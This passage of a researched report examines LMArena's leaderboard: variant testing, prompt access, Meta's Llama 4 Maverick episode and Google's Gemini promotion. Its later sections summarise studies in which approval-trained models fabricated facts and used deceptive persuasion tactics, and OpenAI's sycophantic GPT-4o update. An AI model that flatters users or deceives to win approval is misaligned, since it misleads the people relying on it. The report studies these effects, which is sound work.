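The experiment confirms that a developer could enter the same model twice, wait for the scores and publish the higher one, gaining several places without changing the model. The result gives no reason to think that LMArena miscalculated, and it does not show that a second entry reliably adds 17 points. On average, the better of two copies with these margins would score about 6 points too high.

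The researchers also compared two versions of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B, that had done about equally well in Cohere's internal tests. They scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models in between. The intervals overlap slightly, but a 38-point gap is larger than chance usually produces at this precision, so voters probably did prefer one version, which Cohere's tests had not predicted. LMArena could cite this as a case in which private testing taught a developer something useful, and its critics as proof that private testing helps developers rank higher.

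Singh, Nan and colleagues kept the experiment in their slides for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, along with their conclusion that withholding scores lets developers raise their results. They no longer name the companies in the conference abstract, but still report that one developer tested 27 private variants before making one public, which ranked second.

### Who receives the prompts

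When a developer runs its model on its own servers, it receives the prompts from that model's battles and can learn from them what LMArena's visitors ask. Singh and colleagues estimated each developer's share of this data from the number of battles its models had appeared in. By their estimate, OpenAI received 20.4% and Google 19.2%. Together with Meta and Anthropic, they received 62.8%, 68 times as much as the Allen Institute for AI, Stanford, Princeton and Berkeley combined.

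Part of LMArena's disagreement with these figures is about which models count as open. It objected that the researchers put open models' share at only 8.8%, when its own statistics showed 40.9%. The revised paper gives 8.9% to fully open-source models, which have permissive licences, and 29.7% to "open-weight" models, which anyone can download but under more restrictive licences. The total, 38.6%, is close to LMArena's figure. By either count, companies' closed models received roughly three-fifths of the data.

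Companies that enter more models, including private ones, receive more prompts. Cohere's share of the prompts rose from 5.9% with one variant to 19.4% with three. LMArena also shows some models much more often than others. On their busiest days, one OpenAI model and one Google model each appeared in about 34% of the battles the researchers sampled, while Reka's highest daily share was 3.3%. These peaks come from small samples. OpenAI's was 34 out of 100 battles on 28 February 2025, when its GPT-4.5 preview was new.

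LMArena does not deny the imbalance, but defends showing strong models more often, whoever made them, and says that the largest companies often have several of the best. Singh and colleagues would prefer that it choose the pairs of models whose battles would most reduce uncertainty in the ranking, a method LMArena's founders proposed in their own academic paper. But visitors might enjoy the site less if it often showed them weak models, and every developer would then get fewer votes.

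Appearing more often mainly makes a model's score more precise and does not by itself raise it. The advantage would come from using the prompts to prepare the next model.

The prompts repeat often enough to make this worthwhile. In the data Cohere received between November 2024 and April 2025, removing duplicates eliminated about 20% of prompts on average. In January, 7.3% of December's prompts appeared again word for word, or 9% counting near-copies. Most prompts were still new, but even without exact repeats, a developer can use old prompts to decide how much mathematics, code or Russian to include in its training data, or to write artificial examples that resemble them.

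### What the 112% gain on ArenaHard means

Singh and colleagues tested how useful LMArena data could be by training three versions of a small Cohere model for the same number of steps. The share of training data from LMArena was 0%, 30% or 70%, and the rest came from Cohere's own collection of instructions, multilingual tasks, mathematics and code.

The researchers then gave each version the 500 questions in ArenaHard, a fixed test that LMArena's team compiled from difficult user prompts. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, compared the answers with those of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers also tested the versions on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in academic subjects.

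| Share of training data from LMArena | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The rise from 23.5% to 49.9% is a relative gain of 112%, the figure in the paper's abstract. It does not mean that a model can double its Arena score, or even its win rate, by training on the site's data. LMArena objected that ArenaHard is a small fixed test with no human judges. Singh and colleagues answer that ArenaHard results correlate 98.6% with the public ranking. But that correlation comes from models in general and might not hold for models whose training data closely resembled the test.

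The gain also depends on how good the model already is. In human votes, the same improvement against one opponent would be worth about 200 Arena points, but the first version of Cohere's model started far behind, losing more than three-quarters of its comparisons with a small rival. A leading model that already handles such prompts well has much less to gain from training on them.

The researchers describe the result as a sign of overfitting, which happens when a model learns the peculiarities of a test instead of more general skills. The MMLU scores are consistent with overfitting but do not prove it. They fell by only 0.6 points between the first version and the last, and a short round of training on conversations is unlikely to teach a model much more law or biology. The last version may instead have become better at answering the kind of question people ask chatbots. To find out whether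 LMArena's data had a special effect, the researchers could have trained another version on conversations from a different website and tested both versions on questions from neither site.

The experiment shows that data from the site can greatly improve a small model's performance on similar prompts without improving its results on a standard exam. That makes unequal access to the data a reasonable concern, whether or not anyone calls the result overfitting.

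### Models that stopped appearing

LMArena retires old models from battles to make room for new ones. It officially listed 47 models as retired in spring 2025. Singh and colleagues found that 205 of the 243 public models had almost stopped appearing, with an average of ten battles or fewer between 3 March and 23 April, which they call silent deprecation.

The number of models that disappeared without notice is probably lower than 205, at roughly 170. The paper reports that 80% of closed models, 87.8% of open-weight models and 89% of open-source models were inactive. That comes to about 205 models, but it includes those that were officially retired. Open models were somewhat more likely to disappear than closed ones, but most older models of every kind disappeared.

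Removing a model from battles could affect the ranking because the mix of prompts changes over time. The share of prompts in Russian, for instance, rose from 1% in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024. A model that stopped appearing in 2023 keeps a score from the old mix, even if it would have done unusually well or badly in Russian. Its old battles also still affect the scores of the models it faced.

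Singh and colleagues demonstrated the problem with four imaginary models and two types of task. When they removed one model halfway through, just as the second type became more common, the order of the others changed. But they had designed the models to react strongly to the change. One of them beat the removed model 90% of the time on the first type of task but only 20% on the second. Real models' performance rarely varies that much between kinds of prompt, and the researchers did not estimate how much removals had changed any real score.

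Model retirement is also a poor way for a developer to climb the ranking, since LMArena decides which models to retire. The complaint is mainly about transparency, and LMArena largely accepted it by promising to mark retired models clearly.

### Llama 4 Maverick

In early April 2025, Meta released Llama 4, a family of models that anyone could download. In its announcement, quoted in the newsletter thezvi, Meta promoted one of them, Maverick, with an Arena score of 1,417, which it attributed to an "experimental chat version". According to *Llama's Mixture of Vision-Language Experts*, this version reached second place, behind Gemini 2.5 Pro, but Meta had adapted it for conversation and it was not the Maverick that people could download.

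AI researchers accused Meta of manipulating the leaderboard. In a response that Willison (2025) reproduced on 8 April, LMArena said that Meta's reading of the rules "did not match what we expect from model providers" and that Meta should have made clearer that it had customised the model for human preference. LMArena released more than 2,000 of the battles to the public, promised to change its policies and added the model's downloadable version to the site.

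In a report by The Verge preserved in the AI Incident Database, Meta spokesperson Ashley Gabriel described the entry as a "chat optimized version" that the company had been trying out and that also did well with LMArena's voters. Gabriel added that Meta tested all kinds of customised models. Meta was separately accused of training Llama 4 on questions from standard benchmarks. Ahmad Al-Dahle, its vice-president for generative AI, denied this, according to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*.

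By 12 April the downloadable Maverick ranked 32nd, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). Digital Watch's *Benchmark backlash hits Meta's Maverick model* noted that it ranked below older rivals such as GPT-4o. The Decoder cautioned that score differences between models were often marginal and that some widely used Claude models also ranked surprisingly low. The large drop of thirty places therefore does not show that the downloadable version was a bad model.

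The Verge and heise online reported that Meta had not explicitly broken the site's rules, since developers could test customised models. Publishing the score was more questionable, because LMSYS's 2024 policy limited the public leaderboard to models that outsiders could download or use through a public service. The experimental Maverick apparently met neither condition. If so, LMArena shares responsibility for listing it.

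Meta's "experimental" label was accurate, and a careful reader of the announcement could have noticed it. But a company that promotes a product with a score invites people to assume that the score is for that product. Someone who downloaded Maverick because it was second on LMArena got a different model, which voters liked much less.

People often connect this episode with the 27 private variants. Meta could have picked the experimental Maverick from these, but Singh and colleagues did not identify which codename, if any, it had used. Lucky selection among similar variants is unlikely to explain the fall from second place to 32nd. The two Mavericks were different models. Meta had adapted the one voters preferred to please people in conversation, and had not released it to the public.

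### What LMArena changed

LMArena revised its rules several times after these disputes. The table compares the 2024 policy with LMArena's mid-2025 *Chatbot Arena Policy* and the rules in force by 30 April 2026, the date of Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*.

| Subject | 2024 | Mid-2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several private variants | Not mentioned | Allowed, if the site has capacity | Allowed, if the site has capacity |
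| Scores of unreleased variants | Private | Private | Private |
| Scores from votes before release | No special label | No special label | Preliminary until enough new votes arrive |
| Retired models | No public list promised | Public list from 15 June 2025 | Public list |
| Votes LMArena shares | 20%, periodically | All votes behind the leaderboard, from 1 July 2025 | "A fraction" of its data |

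The preliminary label now covers any model that gathered votes under a codename, whereas LMArena first promised it only when a developer had tested more than ten models in parallel. But the 2026 policy omits LMArena's 2025 commitment to share every vote behind the leaderboard so that outsiders could reproduce the rankings.

The new rules also address the problem with Maverick. A developer can get a score for a model shortly before its general release, but only if it lets people use the model on the site, publicly commits to releasing it within two weeks and confirms in writing that the tested and released versions are identical. If they differ, LMArena removes the model until it can test the released version. The policy requires this written confirmation only for early releases. Once testing of a public model begins, LMArena will not stop it at the developer's request and will publish the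 result.

A developer might also raise a model's score through the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's question. The developer could use it to ask for warmer or longer answers without changing the model. The April 2026 policy let developers choose a system prompt for public models in battles. Arena's current policy no longer mentions this option, but does not prohibit it.

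LMArena has not adopted the two changes that would do most to limit selection among variants. Singh and colleagues, who accept that private testing has legitimate uses, wanted it to publish every variant's score permanently and to cap the number each developer could test, perhaps at three at a time. The current policy sets no cap for individual developers. It does require at least one public model in every battle and reserves at least 20% of battles for public models alone, so up to 80% can include an unreleased model.

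Publishing every score might discourage developers from trying risky ideas, since each failure would become public. Willison proposed a milder option, a footnote on the first-place model listing how many variants its developer had tested and what the others had scored. Readers could take the score at face value if there was only one variant, but if there were 27, they could see whether the whole group had done well or the winner was an exception.

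## How did Google promote Gemini 2.5 Pro's ranking, and do other labs do the same?

Google named LMArena in the opening paragraph of its Gemini 2.5 Pro announcement in March 2025 and advertised the model's Arena results in three more announcements by early June. The public record does not show that Google trained the model for the ranking, or that the model was worse as a result. Other companies also test models on LMArena and advertise their scores, but a study of launches in 2025 suggests that they more often highlight fixed tests of mathematics, science and coding.

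### What Google announced from March to June 2025

Kavukcuoglu (2025), the chief technology officer of Google DeepMind, introduced the model on 25 March in *Gemini 2.5*, writing that it was state of the art on "a wide range of benchmarks" and had entered LMArena in first place "by a significant margin". Kavukcuoglu named no other evaluation in the same paragraph.

Further down, Kavukcuoglu explained that the ranking measures human preferences, and took the result as a sign of "a highly capable model equipped with high-quality style". Google thus presented style as a selling point, while critics of LMArena treat it as a way to win undeserved votes.

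The rest of the announcement was mostly about other tests. A table and charts compared the model with its rivals in mathematics, science, reasoning and coding. Kavukcuoglu also reported 18.8% on Humanity's Last Exam without tools, a record at the time, and 63.8% on SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix bugs in real software. *Google Unveils Gemini 2.5*, a news item from DeepLearning.AI, notes that Google didn't specify the coding agent used for the SWE-bench result. It also reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro beat leading rivals on seven of 12 benchmarks.

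Google released an updated version of Gemini 2.5 Pro on 6 May, about two weeks before I/O, its annual developer conference. Google's *Build rich, interactive web apps with an updated Gemini 2.5 Pro* presented the model's first place on WebDev Arena, LMArena's contest for building web pages, as the main result. The only other score it reported was 84.8% on a test of video understanding. In *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview*, Willison (2025) considered the new rank notable because the model had displaced Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

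At I/O, Google claimed the lead on all of LMArena's leaderboards. Its conference post, *Gemini 2.5*, which has the same main title as the March one, also reported that educators preferred 2.5 Pro to other models for teaching, another comparison by human judges. The post relied mainly on such preferences to promote the version people could already use. The fixed tests it named for this model family were mostly for Deep Think, an experimental mode that only selected testers would receive at first.

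When Google promoted the next version in early June, it first cited a 24-point rise on LMArena, to 1,470, and a 35-point rise on WebDev Arena, to 1,443. It then named a coding test, a science test and Humanity's Last Exam, and put the detailed comparisons in a chart. This time it didn't explain what LMArena measures. *Google releases updated Gemini 2.5 Pro* says Google "often leans on the ratings" from the two sites because it cares about the "vibes" of its models.

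The table converts the margins into expected win rates. Google gave no figure in March, so the first row uses the margin Buntz reported.

| Announcement | Margin | Expected win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 25 March | Close to 40 points above the runner-up on LMArena | 56% |
| 6 May | 147 points above the previous version on WebDev Arena | 70% |
| Early June | 24 points above the previous version on LMArena | 53% |
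| Early June | 35 points above the previous version on WebDev Arena | 55% |

Voters saw the May update as a large improvement. The June improvement was much smaller, and voters would still have preferred the older version's answer about 47 times in 100. "A 24-point jump" sounds like a bigger improvement than that to anyone who doesn't know the scale.

Leads can also shrink quickly. When DeepLearning.AI reported on the March launch, Gemini 2.5 Pro was first with 1,437 points. A version of GPT-4o dated 26 March, the day after Google's announcement, was second with 1,406.

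Google's announcements repeatedly put Arena results first, though they also named many other tests that readers could check the rank against. This ordering is good evidence for Hind's view that companies value high ranks for the attention they bring. Google continued the practice after the April dispute over Llama 4 had publicized the ranking's weaknesses.

### Whether Google trained for the ranking

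To show that Google trained Gemini 2.5 Pro to rank well, someone would need to know how Google decided which answers the model should learn to give. Google might have used Arena votes, for example, or a program that predicts them.

The available evidence is circumstantial. The Cohere-led researchers traced ten private models on the main leaderboard to Google between January and March 2025, just before the launch, so Google was probably comparing versions there. Marini (2026) explains on Google's blog (*How Nano Banana got its name*) that teams often submit unfinished models to LMArena for "early performance signals and real-world, human feedback". Google thus acknowledges that LMArena is useful both during and after development.

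Google also made the kind of changes that voters notice. In June it said it had improved the model's "style and structure" in response to feedback on the previous version, and promised "better-formatted responses". The reviewer of the June version also found the formatting more coherent.

These changes could have been an attempt to win votes, but Google did not say whose feedback it had acted on. People who used the model in the Gemini app or through Google's developer tools might have asked for the same changes. The 24-point rise doesn't prove that Google was trying to win votes, because the answers may also have improved in other ways. In LMSYS's 2024 analysis, formatting had only a small effect on votes once the researchers accounted for length.

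### Whether the model was worse for it

The best test of whether any effort to win votes made Gemini 2.5 Pro worse would be to compare it with a version trained the same way but without that effort. Without that comparison, outsiders can only look for signs that the model was popular on LMArena but disappointing elsewhere.

The launch results show few signs that Gemini 2.5 Pro gained its rank through charm alone. It led on seven of 12 benchmarks, most of which don't measure charm. However, Google chose which benchmarks to report, and a model can lead on them and still be weaker than it might have been.

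Gemini 2.5 Pro also came first in Prolific's survey, which used a paid, balanced sample and which Google didn't select as evidence. This makes it less likely that Google tuned the model narrowly to the habits of LMArena's visitors, since the model's advantage should then have shrunk or disappeared when other people judged it.

Prolific's results can't rule out more general tuning. Prolific also asked people which answers they preferred, so a model trained to please people would probably do well both there and on LMArena. Gemini 2.5 Pro's 13th place on HELM's technical tests is consistent with such tuning. But a model can rank 13th for many reasons, and nobody has shown that Gemini 2.5 Pro would have ranked higher if Google had cared less about votes.

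Unlike Meta with Llama 4 Maverick, Google promoted the March rank of a model that people could use the same day, in Google AI Studio or, with a subscription, in the Gemini app.

### Nano-banana and the publicity value of a secret

In August 2025, Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, a Google model that generates images and edits photographs, became famous through LMArena before Google had publicly identified the model as its own. In late July, Google's team was preparing it for launch and still needed a public codename for the LMArena test. According to Marini, a colleague messaged the product manager Naina Raisinghani at 2:30 in the morning, and Raisinghani suggested "Nano Banana", a combination of two of her nicknames.

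The model appeared on LMArena in early August. It impressed users by keeping people recognisable when it edited their photos and by combining several images convincingly. Raisinghani told Marini that people liked the results first, "and then they found the name funny, and that kind of grew discourse".

BGR's *Mysterious Nano-Banana AI Image Generator Goes Viral* collected ten examples and explained that the only way to use the model was to visit LMArena and compare two anonymous image models. It also reported hints that Google was responsible. Logan Kilpatrick, the head of Google AI Studio, had posted a banana emoji on X, and on 19 August Raisinghani had shared a picture of a banana taped to a wall. The press covered the model again when Google released it and confirmed that it was the maker. Gizmodo's *Mysterious ‘Nano-Banana’ Project Revealed to Be Google’s Latest Image Editor* described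 the company as having come forward.

LMArena also gained a great deal. LMArena's *What is Nano Banana?* credits the model with attracting more than 5 million votes, and counts more than 2.5 million for the model itself. In April, the company had celebrated a total of just over 3 million. Visitors couldn't request nano-banana by name and had to start battles until it appeared, which may explain why so many of the extra votes went to other pairs of models.

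These figures are some of the best evidence for the "viral" process that Hind describes. They come from LMArena, which doesn't say how many votes it would have received anyway, but ordinary growth is unlikely to explain such a large increase.

The publicity might have affected the result too. Hiding a model's name works only if voters can't recognise its output. Someone who had seen dozens of nano-banana pictures online might have learned to recognise them and voted for the model because they were pleased to have found it.

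Such voters are unlikely to explain the whole result. LMArena reported a lead of 171 points, the largest in its history, which corresponds to a win rate of about 73% against the runner-up. If nano-banana merited a 60% win rate, about a third of voters would have had to recognise it and choose it regardless of quality to raise that rate to 73%. Voters probably did like it much better than its rivals.

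LMArena hid the maker's name, but users could still post the model's pictures. The codename, nano-banana, gave them a way to refer to the model and got them guessing who had made it. Anyone who wanted to try it had to use LMArena. Google risked little, because it could have withdrawn the model if it disappointed people, and few of them would have known it was Google's.

Marini's account doesn't suggest that Google planned this from the start. A company writing after a success may leave out some of the planning, but a joke name chosen at the last minute is plausible. The hints on X and the decision to keep the name were deliberate, though. Google made a button in AI Studio yellow, added a banana emoji to the Gemini app and called the next version Nano Banana Pro. In *Nano Banana 2*, Raisinghani (2026) introduced another version that February and called the original "a viral sensation".

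Raisinghani has also given reasons for the model's success that have little to do with LMArena. Google released it to consumers and developers in every country on the same day, and local trends then spread widely, including one that began in Thailand for pictures of people as figurines. LMArena explains the early excitement better than it explains the model's popularity after its release.

Other laboratories also test models under codenames. According to the Wikipedia article *Arena (AI platform)*, OpenAI tested GPT-5 as "summit", and the Chinese company DeepSeek tested prototypes months before its R1 model attracted attention in the West. LMArena has run hundreds of such tests, so a codename alone does not attract wide attention. Nano-banana was also an unusually good model with an unusually funny name, and it produced pictures that anyone could judge at a glance.

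### What companies highlight when they launch a model

Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026) studied other companies as well as Google. They collected the tests that 11 developers highlighted across 139 model releases in 2025. The developers included Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and four Chinese companies. Their paper, *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, calls benchmarks "flexible narrative devices". It discloses that Bohacek used to work for Google DeepMind.

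The researchers read the main announcement for each release, usually a press release or blog post, and recorded the benchmarks by hand. They left out technical reports and model cards, the documents in which developers describe a model's properties and risks, because they wanted to know what companies tell the general public. Of the 139 releases, 112 highlighted at least one benchmark, and the researchers found 231 different benchmarks.

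To compare them, Baack and colleagues calculated

popularity = √(number of developers × number of releases)

A benchmark that nine developers used in 16 releases would score 12, while one that a single developer used in 16 releases would score 4. This prevents a company that releases many models from deciding the order by itself.

AIME 2025, a set of competition mathematics problems, was the most common benchmark, appearing in 46.8% of the announcements the researchers analysed. GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, was second, and the coding test LiveCodeBench was third. The 15th most common, another mathematics competition, appeared in 16.0%. LMArena was not among the top 15.

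That is a surprisingly low place for a ranking with LMArena's reputation, especially as the researchers chose the 11 developers partly for their performance on Chatbot Arena, so most should have had a respectable rank to mention. The result counts against the idea that AI companies generally treat LMArena as the main proof of a model's quality.

However, it doesn't show how often they mention LMArena, and the paper gives no count. According to the documentation for *Benchmarking-Cultures-25*, the study's dataset, a benchmark had to appear by name, with a score, in a main table or figure. This rule is stricter than the one the paper describes. Google's March announcement put LMArena in its most prominent position, but in a sentence without a score, so a count under this rule could miss it.

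The study's categories also suggest caution, because they include tests of how well a model's answers match the preferences of AI judges, but none defined by public votes. The dataset does contain ArenaHard (listed as Arena-Hard-Auto), so some developers highlighted an automatic substitute for the public vote, whether or not they also mentioned the vote itself.

Few tests were widely used. Baack and colleagues found that 63.2% of the benchmarks appeared in only one developer's announcements, and 38.5% in only one release. Companies can choose the tests that suit their models, which makes it hard for readers to compare models from companies that chose different tests. LMArena makes comparison easier because it ranks competing models on the same list.

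LMArena also has an advantage over tests that companies make for themselves, because a high rank depends on people outside the company, even if the company chose which version to enter. Developers had wholly or partly created 36 of the benchmarks they used on their own models, and OpenAI alone highlighted ten of its own.

Criticism may do little to change what companies advertise. In July 2025, the research organisation FutureHouse reported that about 29% of the chemistry and biology answers it checked in Humanity's Last Exam conflicted with published research. More than 60% of the exam's mentions in launch announcements that year came after this report. Companies' continued use of a test, including LMArena, is therefore weak evidence that they have answered its critics.

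Meta was less enthusiastic about the ranking than its promotion of Maverick suggests. In a 2025 interview that Willison quoted, someone speaking for Meta complained that tests such as LMArena often focus on things ordinary people don't do in its products. Meta preferred to develop its models around the intended uses of its own assistant. The company had reason to play down LMArena after the Maverick dispute, but its argument is sound, because a high rank may matter little to a company whose customers want something that voters rarely ask for.

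### The move towards agent and coding tests

Baack and colleagues found that, over the course of 2025, companies' announcements highlighted tests of mathematics, coding and general reasoning less often and tests of agents steadily more often. In agent tests, a model must plan several steps or use other software to finish a job. All 12 planning benchmarks in the dataset dated from 2025.

SWE-bench Verified was already popular, ranking seventh overall and fourth among closed models, which companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic sell without letting people download them. As developers try to sell models that can do work, they have more reason to advertise the tasks their models complete than people's preference for their chatbots' replies.

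This doesn't establish that labs had stopped emphasising Arena ranks by late 2026. The study covers one year, and the decline it reports is in fixed tests of particular skills, so it may be weak evidence about public votes. To find out what Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and xAI now emphasise, someone would have to repeat the count for their 2026 launches and include ranks mentioned in ordinary sentences.

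Such a count would also have to separate LMArena's leaderboards, because a developer that stops advertising its rank on the chat leaderboard may still advertise its rank on another one, for a different kind of work. Like its customers, LMArena has moved toward agentic work. It introduced Code Arena, which evaluates models on agentic coding, in November 2025 and Agent Arena in June 2026.

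## Does competing for approval change how models behave?

Experiments with simulated audiences have shown that training a model to win people's approval can make it less truthful. OpenAI ran into a related problem when it updated ChatGPT in April 2025. There is much less evidence that competition on LMArena has had this effect on the models people use. The model that ranked first there in July 2026 was also one of the least likely to tell users what they wanted to hear.

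The stronger version of Hind's thesis depends on a causal chain: votes show which answers please people, developers train their models to give more of those answers, and the models become more pleasing and less accurate. But a model can become more pleasing without becoming less accurate.

LMArena's voters favour longer and slightly warmer answers, and they reward accuracy only weakly. But their votes show the tastes of a particular group, because, as *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) points out, the data come only from people who chose to use the site and to vote. A developer that trained on these votes would learn this group's preferences, which its customers may not share.

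### Moloch's Bargain

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small language models, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users.

In the sales contest, a model read a real product description from Amazon and wrote two sales pitches. GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, simulated 20 customers with different biographies, who each commented on the pitches and chose one. The researchers then trained the model on the pitch that most customers preferred. In a second version, the model also learned to predict the customers' comments. The other contests worked the same way, with campaign statements based on candidates' biographies and posts based on news articles. Each contest used 1,024 products, candidates or articles for training and another 1,024 for testing.

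Simulated audiences then compared each trained model with its untrained version. A gain of 5 points means the trained model won 55% of these comparisons instead of 50%. A larger OpenAI model, GPT-4o, checked the messages against their sources and flagged misleading or false ones. The table shows results from the second version of the training.

| Contest | Model | Gain in win rate (points) | Misleading or false messages before | After |
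|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 0.5 | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Sales | Llama | 5.9 | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections | Qwen | 3.0 | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Elections | Llama | 4.9 | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media | Qwen | 7.5 | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Social media | Llama | 2.4 | 7.78% | 5.53% |

Qwen made its largest gain on social media, where disinformation also rose the most, from about 17 posts in 1,024 to 49. One news article reported that a bombing in Quetta, Pakistan, had killed at least 78 people, and a trained model changed the number to 80. In a pitch for a watch case, a trained model described a soft silicone material that the product description didn't mention. The models did this although the researchers had told them to stay truthful.

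Llama's social media posts became more popular and contained less disinformation, so competing for approval doesn't always make a model less accurate. In the election contest, populist rhetoric rose from 27% to 30% of Qwen's statements and from 23% to 25% of Llama's. That may be undesirable, but a populist statement isn't necessarily false.

The paper's abstract pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different versions of Llama's training. The version with the 14.0% rise had a sales gain of 5.9 points, so the mismatch hardly affects the conclusion. The 14.0% rise amounts to about three more misleading pitches among 1,024.

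After the simpler training, Qwen's misleading sales pitches rose from about 9 to 15, while its win rate barely changed. Training the model on its own writing may have made it more inventive, whether or not customers liked the results. Training another copy on randomly chosen pitches could show how much of the rise came from customers' approval.

Real people also preferred the trained Llama in a test that covered only sales, choosing its pitches 520 times out of 925, or 56%. On LMArena's scale, that would be a lead of just over 40 points.

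El and Zou repeated the training with simulated people described by traits such as age, education and income instead of by biography. Misleading sales pitches and populist rhetoric rose again, by averages of 18% and 19%. But election disinformation was unchanged on average, and encouragement of harmful behaviour on social media fell slightly. The side effects of training models to win approval therefore depend partly on the audience.

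El and Zou did not test LMArena, where visitors ask their own questions and the models usually have nothing to sell. The simulated customers saw only the pitches, but LMArena visitors can also look up an answer or notice a mistake from their own knowledge. El and Zou acknowledge that real users might penalise fabrications in this way. But a voter who knows nothing about the subject and doesn't check is in a similar position to the simulated customers.

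### A courtroom experiment

Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, found a similar effect by a different method. They used records of criminal trials at London's Old Bailey from 1674 to 1913, with one language model playing the prosecutor and another a juror. After each of three exchanges, the juror gave the probability that it would convict. The prosecutor had a fixed list of evidence, so the researchers could count any other evidence it cited as a fabrication.

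Apart from a small bonus for correct formatting, the prosecutor's reward was

reward = juror's final probability − juror's initial probability

Before training, the two main models raised a stubborn juror's probability from 10% to an average of 47% or 59%, depending on the model. After 100 training steps, both raised it to 96%. Fabrications rose from about one per trial to more than six, and the number of different deceptive or coercive tactics per trial rose by more than 25%.

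Logical appeals, an honest tactic, were also associated with larger changes in the juror's view. But the reward didn't depend on how the prosecutor persuaded the juror, so training could favour whichever effective tactics were easiest to find. The models also became worse at recognising fabrications when the researchers asked whether particular claims were true.

Wei and colleagues tried several remedies. Telling the models which tactics were unacceptable helped at first, but the benefit faded as training continued. Teaching them to detect fabrications made them almost perfect at that task and barely changed how they argued. The most effective single remedy was to change the reward:

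reward = change in juror's probability − 0.3 × number of unacceptable tactics

The penalty cut the use of such tactics by more than half, but the models became only about 26% more persuasive, a much smaller gain than without it. Showing the models honest arguments from a stronger model before training improved both results. The same program assigned the penalties and measured the outcome, so some of the apparent improvement may come from tactics it failed to recognise.

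Deception doesn't always help a model win. In *Evolving Deception* (2026), a study of AI agents making competing bids, GPT-5 deceived more when explicitly allowed to, but didn't win more often.

Companies that sell chatbots normally reward them for accuracy and safety as well as popularity. If the rewards for accuracy and safety are strong enough, these chatbots are less prone to this problem than a model trained only to convince a juror.

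### OpenAI's GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, when about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind it. The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic, meaning more likely to flatter or agree with users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. OpenAI's other rewards were not strong enough to prevent this. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI acknowledged that the model had also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

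During training, OpenAI scores a model's answers with several reward signals, which cover qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The April update added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, along with changes meant to make better use of memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check".

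OpenAI released the update after its standard evaluations generally looked good and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none of the release tests specifically measured sycophancy. OpenAI later called its decision to go with the users' response "the wrong call".

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI clearly saw the problem. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day. OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, thought using thumbs-up data at all was risky.

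The feedback came from ChatGPT's users, not from LMArena, so the episode doesn't show that the ranking made GPT-4o sycophantic. The version of GPT-4o that ranked second on LMArena in mid-April dated from 26 March, before the update.

OpenAI's experience shows that rewarding approval can probably cause sycophancy in a major commercial product. The cause is uncertain because OpenAI changed several things at once, described its explanation as an early assessment, and did not publish a comparison with an otherwise identical model trained without the thumbs-up data.

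The episode also shows a weakness in using approval as a test. OpenAI trained the model partly on users' reactions, then decided to release it partly because other users liked it. If people enjoy flattery, they may reward it both times. LMArena's votes could miss the problem for the same reason, especially since a visitor who compares two answers doesn't see what happens when a model agrees with someone for months.

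OpenAI responded by adding sycophancy tests to its release process. It also promised to block a launch over problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality, even if users in trials liked the model.

### What Meta and OpenAI wanted from the ranking

In Patel's *Mark Zuckerberg*, a podcast interview that Willison quoted on 1 May 2025, Meta's chief executive said that putting too much effort into optimising for rankings like LMArena's "has led us astray". He said this had not produced the best product, the most use or the best feedback for Meta AI, the company's assistant. He also said it had been "relatively easy" for his team to tune a version of Llama 4 Maverick that could rank near the top.

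This is valuable evidence, because few executives describe how rankings affect their engineers' work. But Zuckerberg was talking about public benchmarks in general as well as LMArena, and he gave no figures. He also said Meta had not tuned the released Maverick for the ranking at all, so it is unclear which models he meant. He did not say those models had become less accurate or more sycophantic.

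A company that stops pursuing LMArena votes can still train its model to flatter its own customers. Zuckerberg preferred to judge models by what people said they wanted from Meta AI and how they used it. Those signals are closer to the product than an LMArena vote, but they are still forms of approval. OpenAI's thumbs-up data also came from people using its product.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was still pursuing a high rank in December 2025. Tangermann writes in *Details Emerge on Sam Altman’s Panic Sweats* that the Wall Street Journal had obtained a memo in which Altman told staff that "we should be at the top of things like LM arena". The newspaper also reported that he wanted to make "better use of user signals".

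Tangermann took this to mean that OpenAI would pursue engagement even if its models became more sycophantic. The quoted words don't establish that, since user signals also include complaints about mistakes. The memo is still better evidence that the ranking influenced development than a launch announcement would be, because Altman was setting a goal for his staff rather than advertising a result to customers.

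### Whether highly ranked models are more sycophantic

If LMArena mainly rewarded flattery, the models at the top should flatter more than those below them. Recent measurements don't show this.

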